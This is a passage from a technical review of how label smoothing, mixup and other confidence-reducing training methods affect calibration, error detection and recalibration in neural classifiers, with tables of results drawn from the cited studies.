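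If the problem comes from inputs that the network fits imperfectly, it should be worse on unfamiliar inputs. To check this, the researchers added 50,889 sketches of ImageNet objects to the 40,000 photographs and accepted each network's most confident 10% of predictions (9,088). The table shows how many of these were sketches for each network, and the error rates on the accepted photographs and sketches.

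| Network | Smoothing (a) | Sketches accepted | Error on photographs | Error on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1,148 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 2,280 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8% | 27.4% |
| ViT-S | 0 | 559 | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| ViT-S | 0.1 | 859 | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| ViT-S | 0.2 | 1,161 | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| ViT-S | 0.3 | 1,470 | 3.3% | 20.0% |

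The strongest smoothing roughly doubled the number of sketches among ResNet-50's most confident tenth of predictions, and raised the number of mistakes among them from 74 to 647. The extra sketches can't fully explain the increase, because the error rate on the accepted photographs also tripled. ViT-S changed in the same way but by less.

The smaller experiments in the paper's appendices gave similar results, but they are weaker evidence. For a DenseNet (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-100, smoothing worsened selective classification without improving accuracy. Xia and colleagues also trained small networks on two tables of customer records, to predict whether a bank's marketing calls would succeed and whether visitors to a shopping site would buy something, and a recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Smoothing increased the AURC in all three tasks, although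 the smoothed network for film reviews made fewer mistakes. But these three tasks have only two possible answers each, and the researchers used a = 0.6, which turns targets of 1 and 0 into 0.7 and 0.3 and is much stronger than usual. The effect on the customer records was also small, and the networks made so few errors that the curves could vary noticeably between training runs.

### Other methods that improve calibration

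Before this work, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), had found that several methods known to improve calibration make mistakes harder to detect. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and measured how well the top probability separated right answers from wrong ones. Besides smoothing and mixup, they tested focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently; CS-KD, which penalises differences between the predictions for two examples of the same class; and an L1 penalty on large logits. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

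| Network | Hard targets | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss | CS-KD | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.869 | 0.907 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.853 | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.860 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

Label smoothing gave the lowest AUROC for every network. It lowered AUROC much less on harder datasets, by 0.010 to 0.022 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.009 for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), a later version of the paper with a supplement, adds MobileNet-v2 and EfficientNet, two networks designed to need little computation. Smoothing lowered the AUROC of both, by 0.025 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.005 to 0.010 on CIFAR-100.

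The damage seems to be concentrated among the most confident answers. Zhu and colleagues also set the threshold low enough to accept 95% of the right answers and measured the share of wrong answers that got through. By this measure, smoothing did better than hard targets in four of the eight pairings of network and dataset. Xia and colleagues' curves show the same pattern, with little harm at high coverage and severe harm at low coverage. A smoothed network may therefore seem fine to an operator who wants to reject only the most doubtful answers but be unusable for one who needs a very low error rate.

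Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to how calibration is measured. The ECE compares averages, so a method can improve it by lowering the confidence of every answer until the average matches the accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 networks, smoothing and mixup lowered the confidence of right answers during training, and smoothing made the confidence of right and wrong answers overlap more. They suggest that such methods erase information about how hard each example is. Temperature scaling barely raised the AUROC, even when the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the temperature on the test set.

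However, calibration can improve without making right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut the ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) also argues, against the 2022 paper, that a suitable calibration technique can help detect mistakes in certain tasks.

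*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that many methods for detecting unfamiliar kinds of input also make ordinary mistakes harder to detect, because they lower confidence in right answers. One of these methods normalises the logits during training. A similar operation applied after training makes mistakes easier to detect in networks trained with label smoothing.

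### Recovering the ranking from the logits

Cattelan and Silva proposed logit normalisation as a repair for networks that are already trained. It replaces the top softmax probability with a different confidence score, computed in three steps:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit, which gives a vector c.
2. Compute the size of that vector as (Σₖ |cₖ|ʳ)^(1/r), for some exponent r.
3. Divide the largest entry of c by this size, and use the result as the confidence.

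The researchers choose the value of r that gives the lowest AURC on labelled images that the network did not train on. Fewer than 500 images were enough for ImageNet. Accuracy doesn't change because the predicted answers stay the same.

The normalised score can rank predictions differently from softmax confidence. Suppose a network with 1,000 possible answers processes two photographs. After the first step, the two largest logits are 15 and 13 for the first photograph and 20 and 18 for the second, and the rest are close to zero. Softmax depends on the differences between logits. The two largest differ by 2 in both cases, so both photographs get a confidence of 0.88. The normalised score depends on ratios. The second-largest logit is 87% of the largest for the first photograph and 90% for the second, so with r = 5 the first scores 0.923 and the second, despite its higher logits, scores 0.911.

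This helps only if higher logits go with mistakes, as they do in smoothed networks. Xia and colleagues grouped ResNet-50's answers on the evaluation images by top probability. Within each group, the smoothed network's largest logit tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, as the suppression gradient implies. The network trained with hard targets showed little difference. The same pattern appeared in ViT-S, DeepLabV3+ and the DenseNet.

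Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to those trained on hard targets and preserved any accuracy gained from smoothing. It barely helped the hard-target networks, whose logits contained no comparable information. In one street scene, a large area of misclassified pixels were still among the most confident after normalisation, whether the network was trained on hard or smoothed targets.

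Cattelan and Silva found that normalisation and similar adjustments considerably improved the ranking in 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers and made no real difference to the other 26. They measured ranking with a version of the AURC where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. EfficientNet-V2-XL improved from 0.440 to 0.169 and could then reach a risk of 2% at 55.3% coverage. Temperature scaling improved it only to 0.351 when they chose the temperature for calibration, but to 0.196 when they chose it for ranking. This is a much larger gain than Zhu and colleagues got from temperature scaling, but EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst ranking of any network in an earlier survey and so had more room to improve.

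Researchers disagree about why normalisation works. Cattelan and Silva suggest that some networks give too much probability to very unlikely answers, and that normalisation reduces the influence of those answers. Xia and colleagues consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain how right and wrong predictions differ. But the simpler account is favoured by another of Cattelan and Silva's results, in which they used the gap between the two largest logits as the confidence score. This gap doesn't depend on how high the logits are, so it can't reflect the difference that Xia and colleagues identified. It still improved EfficientNet-V2-XL to 0.194, and over all 84 networks it achieved about 80% of the average gain from normalisation. Both mechanisms may contribute, but the 84 networks differ in much more than their training targets, so we can't tell from these figures how much each one matters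 for label smoothing.

On either account, the logits still contained information about likely errors, but the top softmax probability no longer reflected it. Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that smoothing erases this information is therefore too strong, at least for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which both groups studied. A lower AUROC for a network's output confidence doesn't establish that the network can no longer distinguish its likely mistakes.

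### From logits to hidden states

None of these experiments fitted a probe to hidden states. Any information in the logits must also be in the last hidden state, though a linear probe might miss a non-linear score such as the normalised one. The hidden state may also contain information that the logits lack, so a poor ranking from the logits does not rule out a better one from a probe. For example, the networks for film reviews and customer records each have a single output logit that determines the probability. No new score based on that output could improve the ranking much, but a probe could still use the rest of the hidden state.

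Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much information the last hidden state adds to the output confidence. At any given point, a small change in the hidden state affects the top probability only through its component along one direction. ViT-B/16's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so small changes along the other 767 leave the probability almost unchanged. Shin and Kim removed the directions in which the hidden states vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and repeat what the output already shows. They then measured the distance between what remained of the hidden state and the same part of the hidden states of training examples that the network had correctly placed in the predicted class, and combined this distance with the top probability.

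The combined score matched or beat the top probability in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unfamiliar images, as measured by an AURC adjusted for accuracy. The gains were small. Averaged over 77 such tests, the AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. The improvement was generally larger where the output confidence was worse. If that pattern holds for smoothed networks, using their hidden states should help more. But Shin and Kim did not compare smoothed networks with hard-target ones, and the tight clusters that smoothing produces could make such distances less informative.

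A result in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) suggests how to test this. The paper compares two estimates of the classifier's loss on each input, one from a second model and one implied by the classifier's own probabilities. If the best second model is more accurate by an amount A, bad ranking adds at most √(2A) to the risk. A probe on the hidden states could serve as the second model. A small A would then show that the output ranking is already nearly as good as it can be. A large A would be harder to interpret for a smoothed network, because a probe could predict the loss better just by correcting confidence that is too low on every example, even if the order was already right.

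## Mixup: training on blended inputs and labels

Mixup replaces each training example with a weighted average of two. It takes a photograph xᵢ with hard target yᵢ, picks a second photograph xⱼ at random, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.6, mixup blends a cat photo and a dog photo with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the target is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Mixup draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. At α = 1, all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Smaller values of α put most λ values close to 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like one of the original photos. As α approaches zero, mixup becomes ordinary training on hard targets.

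Unlike a smoothed target, a blended target matches something visible in the input. But averaged over many random draws, mixup also includes some ordinary label smoothing.

### Shrinkage plus noise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, use a decomposition that Carratino and colleagues published in 2020. It makes no difference which of the two photographs comes first, so let λ be the larger weight, which lies between 1/2 and 1, and let λ̄ be its average. Then

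x̃ = x̄ + λ̄(xᵢ − x̄) + noise

ỹ = ȳ + λ̄(yᵢ − ȳ) + noise

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and the average target over the training set. The first part moves every example towards the average. The noise depends on the partner and the weight, and it averages to zero.

At α = 1, the larger weight is uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1, so its mean is λ̄ = 0.75. With ten equally common classes, ȳ gives 0.1 to each, so the shrunken target for a cat is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775 for cat and 0.025 for each other class. Label smoothing with a = 0.25, two and a half times the usual strength of 0.1, produces the same target. The equivalent strength is about 0.18 at α = 0.5 and about 0.06 at α = 0.1.

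The noise is the difference between the real target and the shrunken one. In the example with λ = 0.6, the real target is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so the noise is −0.175 for cat, +0.375 for dog and −0.025 for each of the other eight classes. The noise identifies the other class in the picture, and label smoothing has no equivalent.

### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

Mixup initially had a good reputation for calibration. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati et al., 2019) found that it reduced the ECE of image classifiers on several datasets, and of text classifiers when it blended word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) instead of pixels. The benefit depended on α. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 2.3% with hard targets and 1.9% with α = 0.4, but 10% with α = 1, because strong mixup made the network underconfident. Accuracy was about 96%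 at both settings of α and 95.1% with hard targets.

The same paper reports that mixup made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. For a network trained on STL-10, the AUROC for telling STL-10 photographs from unseen ImageNet classes rose from 0.806 to 0.833, and for telling them from random noise it rose from 0.733 to 0.959. These results are for one architecture. Detecting mistakes is a different task, and mixup lowered the AUROC for it in all four CIFAR-10 networks that Zhu and colleagues tested.

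Thulasidasan and colleagues deliberately left temperature scaling out of their main calibration comparison, since they wanted to see what training alone did. Wang and colleagues put it back in. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with three values of α. Before temperature scaling, mixup had a lower ECE than hard targets in about 60% of the 48 comparisons. After it, mixup was worse in about 82%, counting each comparison once with a temperature chosen on validation data and once with the best temperature for the test data. The ResNet-110 results show the pattern, with the ECE before and after scaling:

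| Dataset | Hard targets | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.43% → 0.75% | 2.46% → 1.08% | 13.8% → 1.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78% → 0.83% | 2.55% → 1.08% | 10.5% → 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% → 2.64% | 5.95% → 1.37% | 7.50% → 3.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7% → 1.36% | 9.76% → 1.55% | 4.98% → 2.26% |

Mixup often makes a network better calibrated before scaling but worse calibrated after it, compared with hard targets. The harm after scaling is small. At α = 1, it raised ECE by an average of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. CIFAR-100 was a partial exception. There, mixup with α = 0.1 still beat hard targets after scaling for all four ResNets, and the ResNet-18 did better with mixup at every α. Mild mixup also raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 2 points on average, a little over half the gain from stronger mixup, so improving accuracy on that dataset did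 not require giving up calibration.

The result also depends on the measure. An appendix to the paper reports log loss after scaling, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. By that measure, mixup with α = 1 was slightly better than hard targets on both CIFAR datasets and worse on the other two datasets.

### Which part of mixup does the damage

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues took mixup apart into four variants:

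- Shrinkage only: every input and target moves towards the average, with no noise.
- Labels only: the input is an ordinary photograph, but its target is blended with another one's.
- Same class: the network trains on blends of two photographs of the same class, so the target stays hard.
- Inputs only: the network trains on blends of any two photographs, with the first one's hard target.

The table gives the average change in ECE after temperature scaling, in percentage points, compared with ordinary hard-target training.

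| Variant | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixup, α = 1 | +0.36 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.51 |
| Shrinkage only | +0.55 | +0.91 | +2.24 | +1.26 |
| Labels only | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Same class | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
| Inputs only | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |

The two variants with soft targets did worse than hard-target training on all four datasets, and the two with hard targets did better on three. Wang and colleagues conclude that blended labels cause the harm, by penalising confidence and leaving less room for improvement after training. This seems right but incomplete, because the table also shows that full mixup did much less harm than blended labels alone. On CIFAR-100 the increase was 0.10 points for full mixup and 1.56 for blended labels alone.

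A likely reason is that the labels-only variant gives a clear photograph of a cat a target of 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog, even though nothing in the image suggests a dog. The network can respond only by becoming less sure of everything. In full mixup, the image is blended too, so the network can learn to be unsure about blends and stay fairly sure about ordinary photographs. If this is right, the harm comes mostly from softening labels without regard to the input, as label smoothing does.

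Thulasidasan and colleagues had also found that blending inputs while keeping hard targets did not bring mixup's calibration benefit. The two results are compatible because hard targets leave a network overconfident, which raises its raw ECE, but a single temperature applied afterwards can correct most of that overconfidence.

Some of the gap also comes from temperature scaling itself. Histogram binning is a more flexible correction that replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with shrinkage only, the ECE was 5.24% after temperature scaling but 1.35% after binning. With hard targets, the figures were 2.56% and 1.29%. The shrinkage-only network's confidence was evidently distorted in a way that no single temperature could fix, but that does not necessarily mean it had lost information. Binning was erratic elsewhere,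 though. It left a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with full mixup at an ECE of 6.14%, compared with 0.91% after temperature scaling.

### Separating the two outputs

Keeping the hard targets would fix the calibration but lose most of mixup's benefit. The same-class and inputs-only variants were always less accurate than full mixup on the CIFAR datasets, and on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet they were less accurate than ordinary training.

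Wang and colleagues' repair blends the same two photographs twice, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, and then works backwards. Mixup encourages a network's output to change in proportion to the blend. If it does so exactly, and the network's logits for the original photographs are zₐ and z_b, then the logits for the two blends are

z₁ = λ₁zₐ + (1 − λ₁)z_b

z₂ = λ₂zₐ + (1 − λ₂)z_b

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution for the first photograph is

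zₐ = [(1 − λ₂)z₁ − (1 − λ₁)z₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Suppose the cat logit would be 6 for a cat photograph and −1 for a dog photograph. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3 on the cat photograph, the blends have cat logits of 5.3 and 1.1, and the formula gives (0.7 × 5.3 − 0.1 × 1.1) / 0.6 = 6. The loss compares each recovered output with that photograph's own hard target, so the network trains on blended images without blended labels. Because real networks are only roughly linear, the recovered outputs contain errors, and dividing by a small λ₁ − λ₂ would magnify them. One version therefore keeps the two weights more than 1/2 apart.

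The most accurate version also separates and re-blends the hidden states after each block of layers. Compared with hard targets, it lowered the ECE after temperature scaling by an average of 0.04 to 0.53 points. It also raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 3.4 points, and on the CIFAR datasets its accuracy was within 0.2 points of ordinary mixup's. This is the strongest evidence that mixup's accuracy gains don't depend on soft targets.

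### When mixup can do what temperature scaling cannot

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that mixup lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, and raises it when the model has far fewer. In their setup, the inputs of two classes, +1 and −1, form two round Gaussian clouds. The classifier's weight vector θ is the average of xᵢyᵢ over n examples, and its confidence grows with the length of θ. Sampling error in the p weights adds about σ²p/n to the squared length, where σ is the spread of each cloud. This makes large models overconfident, and mixup helps by shortening θ.

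Because the cross terms nearly cancel when the classes are balanced, blending in this model shortens θ by multiplying it by approximately the average of λ² + (1 − λ)², which is 2/3 at α = 1. Temperature scaling with T = 1.5 would do the same. The theorem therefore explains why mixup improves raw calibration, but it gives no reason to prefer mixup to temperature scaling, and the change it describes doesn't alter the ranking of predictions. It also fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which the larger ResNets almost always did worse with mixup after rescaling. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend mixup mainly where labelled data are too scarce to set some aside for rescaling.

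Chidambaram and Ge (2023) give a stronger argument for mixup in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. Suppose two of K classes overlap, so that for some inputs each of the two labels is right half the time. A network that fits its training data perfectly has confidently memorised one label for each training example in this region. If its logits also change slowly as the input changes, it will be just as confident about new inputs nearby, and wrong about half of them. The correct output is 1/2 for each of the two classes. But the network's logit for the other plausible class is about as low as its logits for the irrelevant classes, so raising the temperature moves the output towards 1/K for every class. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, even at the best possible temperature, the remaining error grows with the amount of overlap and with the logarithm of K.

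Mixup can avoid this because it fills the overlapping region with blends of neighbouring examples from both classes, and these blends have mixed targets. For a version of mixup, Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error stays below a constant however much the classes overlap. This version must blend d + 1 nearby examples when inputs have d dimensions, which would be 3,073 examples for CIFAR photographs. They conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks.

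Their experiments support the argument, at least for the kind of network it describes. With two 300-dimensional Gaussian clouds that barely overlapped, hard targets with temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.1%, compared with 11.6% for mixup without it. When the clouds overlapped almost completely, the figures were 46.9% and 19.5%. They then created overlap in image datasets by swapping labels between pairs of classes. The table shows the ECE of a ResNeXt-50 after temperature scaling:

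| Dataset | Labels swapped | Hard targets | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 22.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | half | 55.4% | 16.4% |
| SVHN | none | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| SVHN | half | 48.0% | 12.0% |

The 22.6% figure for CIFAR-10 with correct labels is very high, and temperature scaling had lowered it only slightly, from 23.2%. On the same dataset, temperature scaling brought all four of Wang and colleagues' hard-target ResNets below 1%. Chidambaram and Ge explain that they trained to zero error without weight decay or data augmentation, both of which most engineers use. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide for a normally regularised classifier with mostly correct labels. Mixup is more useful for a network that has memorised noisy labels.

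In that second situation the benefit would go beyond calibration. The memorising network is as confident about ambiguous inputs as about clear ones, so its output cannot separate them at any temperature, while a network that is less confident in the overlapping region can tell them apart by its output. However, Chidambaram and Ge did not measure how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, or check whether the memorising network's hidden states still distinguished the two kinds of input.

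### Mixup in ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The average is less confident than its members wherever they disagree, which usually corrects overconfidence. Members trained with mixup have no overconfidence left to correct, so averaging can make the ensemble underconfident. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that mixup raised the accuracy of an ensemble of four networks on CIFAR-10 from 96.7% to 97.1%, but also raised its ECE from 0.78% to 6.15%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 2.1% to 9.42%. Strong label smoothing had a similar effect. On artificially corrupted photographs, where the ensembles were overconfident, mixup lowered the ECE.

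Wen and colleagues blame a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement within the ensemble already represents model uncertainty, and the soft targets add data uncertainty that clear photographs don't have. As a remedy, they compare accuracy with confidence on validation data after each epoch and apply mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. Cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of epochs, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. For an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, this cut the CIFAR-10 ECE from 6.4% to 1.2% with almost no change in accuracy. It was less effective for an ensemble of four separate networks, whose ECE fell only to 1.92%, still above the 0.78% without mixup. Rahaman and Thiery proposed a simpler remedy, temperature scaling, at about the same time.

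### More realistic blends

When mixup blends a photo of a cat with one of a dog, the result doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, argue that this is the main reason mixup fails to improve calibration, because what a network learns about uncertainty from such images does not carry over to real ones. They instead use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to produce a single animal with features of both classes. By starting from the same noise each time and changing only the requested mixture, they create a series in which one animal turns smoothly into the other.

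The requested mixture is a poor label, because a picture made from a half-and-half request may look almost entirely like a cat. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate the label from the picture, using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They find how far the picture's features lie along the line from the average dog to the average cat, as a fraction f, and set the cat's share of the label to

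1 / (1 + exp(−s(f − 1/2)))

where s controls how quickly the label changes from dog to cat. They also replace cross-entropy with squared error, which they argue fits sharp and soft targets more evenly.

Luo and colleagues report better calibration than earlier methods. But their method changes the images, labels and loss together and uses two large networks trained on other data, so the overall result can't show that realism caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues' ablations are some evidence against the idea that realism matters, since equally unrealistic images with hard targets gave good calibration after scaling on three datasets. However, the networks in those ablations did not have to learn uncertainty from the blends, and Luo and colleagues think realism is needed for that.

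### Hidden states under mixup

To match a mixup target of λ for cat and 1 − λ for dog, the cat logit must exceed the dog logit by ln[λ/(1 − λ)], which is 0 for an even blend, 1.1 for λ = 0.75 and 2.2 for λ = 0.9. The logits are a linear function of the last hidden state, so that state has to record how far a blend lies between the two classes. Label smoothing doesn't require this, because its target logit gap is the same for every cat image.

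*Pushing Boundaries* (2024) examined the last-layer activations of networks trained with mixup, across several datasets and architectures. When both blended examples came from the same class, their activations formed the evenly spaced arrangement known from neural collapse, and each class aligned with its template. The paper also derives the optimal activations for every pair of classes and every λ, treating the hidden states as free variables and assuming evenly spaced templates. These results concern training data, and the paper does not relate the geometry to the network's mistakes.

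A linear probe may still have difficulty reading this uncertainty. Suppose the class centres are evenly spaced, the network is equally accurate on every class, and a photograph halfway between cat and dog has a hidden state halfway between the two centres. If a probe gives every class centre the same score, it must also give that score to every point on the straight lines between them, because it is linear. The ambiguous photograph would therefore score as highly as a typical cat. The softmax would give the halfway point a much lower top probability, and a small non-linear probe could learn to do the same. To detect the ambiguity, a linear probe would have to rely on curvature in the path between classes, on other dimensions of the hidden state, or on some classes being harder than others.

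A linear probe's low score on the last layer of a mixup network would be weak evidence that the network no longer encodes its uncertainty. A fairer test would be to train networks that differ only in α, fit linear and non-linear probes to several layers, and compare both kinds of probe with the output probabilities on unblended photographs.

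## How much uncertainty can be recovered from each layer

Calibratability is how low a network's calibration error can go once someone adjusts its outputs after training. In *Calibration Bottleneck* (2024), Wang and Zhang define it relative to a particular adjustment, usually temperature scaling. The more calibratable of two networks is the one with lower error after that adjustment. Mixup often made networks less calibratable. The measure excludes a network's general level of confidence, which soft targets shift and which is easy to correct, so it reflects the uncertainty information left after training better than raw calibration error does.

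### What recalibration can repair

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical basis by splitting a classifier's expected loss into two parts. Refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any function of the classifier's outputs could achieve, and calibration error is the rest, which the best such function would remove.

The earlier example of a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly shows the difference. Log loss measures how well confidence predicts whether each answer is right. If the model's confidence is always 80%, the loss is 0.50, and no adjustment to the confidence can reduce it because every answer has the same value. If it is 99% for right answers and 98% for wrong ones, the loss is higher, at 0.79, but mapping 99% to 100% and 98% to 0% would reduce it to zero.

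Refinement error can't be computed exactly because that would require searching over every possible recalibration function, so Berta and colleagues estimate it by the loss that remains after temperature scaling. Studies of calibratability mostly report the ECE after temperature scaling, which is a weaker guide because even an uninformative constant confidence can have an ECE of zero.

### Penalties on confidence

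Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinary training with three methods that discourage confident outputs. Label smoothing does this with soft targets, while an L1 penalty on the logits and focal loss keep hard targets. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss −log p by (1 − p)^γ. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, five times each. The table shows the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

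| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% → 0.72% | 1.84% → 1.35% | 1.85% → 1.22% | 1.01% → 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% → 0.95% | 2.72% → 2.54% | 2.93% → 2.71% | 3.00% → 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% → 1.35% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 8.07% → 3.92% | 2.34% → 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% → 3.11% | 5.85% → 5.22% | 13.31% → 2.71% | 3.82% → 3.77% |

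Ordinary training had the highest ECE on all four datasets before scaling and the lowest on three of them afterwards, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. The researchers chose each penalty's strength to minimise ECE on the test data before scaling, which favoured the penalties in that comparison but not necessarily in the one after scaling.

With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, ordinary training had the lowest ECE on all four datasets, but its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-10 shrank from 1.59 points to 0.20. Much of label smoothing's disadvantage on that dataset therefore came from a distortion that a single temperature couldn't correct. Binning can't show whether label smoothing also lost information, because it would calibrate even a score that carried no information.

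Wang, Feng and Zhang looked for lost information more directly. Networks tend to learn easy examples first, so the researchers measured each training example's difficulty by the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the largest logit varied widely and differed somewhat between examples learned early and those learned late. With label smoothing or the L1 penalty, the largest logits fell in a narrow band where the two groups overlapped. The researchers conclude that the penalties remove information about how hard an example is.

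They also tracked the ECE during training, choosing the best temperature on the test data at every epoch. With label smoothing, the ECE began to rise around the 10th epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after the 100th on CIFAR-100. Stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further. They attribute the rise to the network starting to fit the hard examples at this stage while label smoothing limits its confidence in the easy ones, which makes the two difficult to tell apart.

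Label smoothing sets the same logit gap for every training example, so a network that fits its targets well must give easy and hard examples similar logits. This is good evidence that the largest logit reveals little about uncertainty on training examples, but it is weaker evidence about hidden states. The constraint doesn't apply to new examples, and the other logits may contain information about uncertainty that the largest one lacks, as the success of logit normalisation suggests.

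Since penalising confidence may be harmful, Wang, Feng and Zhang tried rewarding it with an inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ log p, which gives more weight to confident examples. It mostly made networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ordinary training remained very good on SVHN, and mild focal loss did best on 20 Newsgroups, so no single loss produced the most calibratable network on every dataset. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) later proposed a compromise, a focal loss that also accounts for the strongest alternative to the labelled answer.

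### Calibration at different depths

Wang and Zhang asked where in a network calibratability declines. They froze a trained network and trained a linear classifier for ten epochs to predict the image's class from the activations at one layer. They then applied temperature scaling to the classifier, measured its ECE, and repeated the procedure at other layers.

The main experiment varied weight decay, a penalty on the size of a network's weights, and used no soft targets. On CIFAR-100, increasing the weight decay of a ResNet-18 first lowered its raw expected calibration error (ECE), then raised it. The ECE after temperature scaling rose throughout, even as the network became more accurate.

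In VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the ECE after scaling formed a U shape across the layers. It was high for classifiers on the early layers and much lower for those on the middle layers, then rose sharply over the last few. Accuracy improved with depth but had almost levelled off by the time the ECE began to rise. In ResNet-18, classifiers on the 17th layer were on average only 0.14 percentage points more accurate than those on the 15th, but much worse calibrated.

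At the 11th and 13th layers of ResNet-18, all the networks had a similar ECE regardless of weight decay. The networks with stronger weight decay differed from the rest only at the 15th and 17th layers. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that the choice of loss changes mainly the last third of a network.

An appendix repeats the procedure for networks trained with other methods, including three that use soft targets: label smoothing with strength 0.1, mixup with α = 1, and self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network of the same design. These networks also showed a pronounced U shape on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the last layers were also harmful, but less so. Since ordinary hard-target training produces the same shape, soft targets can't be its only cause.

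The table compares the complete networks after temperature scaling. Each figure is the ECE averaged over two architectures. The last row shows the results for progressive freezing, Wang and Zhang's remedy.

| Training | Targets | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | hard | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Stronger weight decay | hard | 0.9% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
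| Focal loss | hard | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Label smoothing | soft | 1.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Self-distillation | soft | 1.3% | 1.5% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Mixup | soft | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Progressive freezing | hard | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

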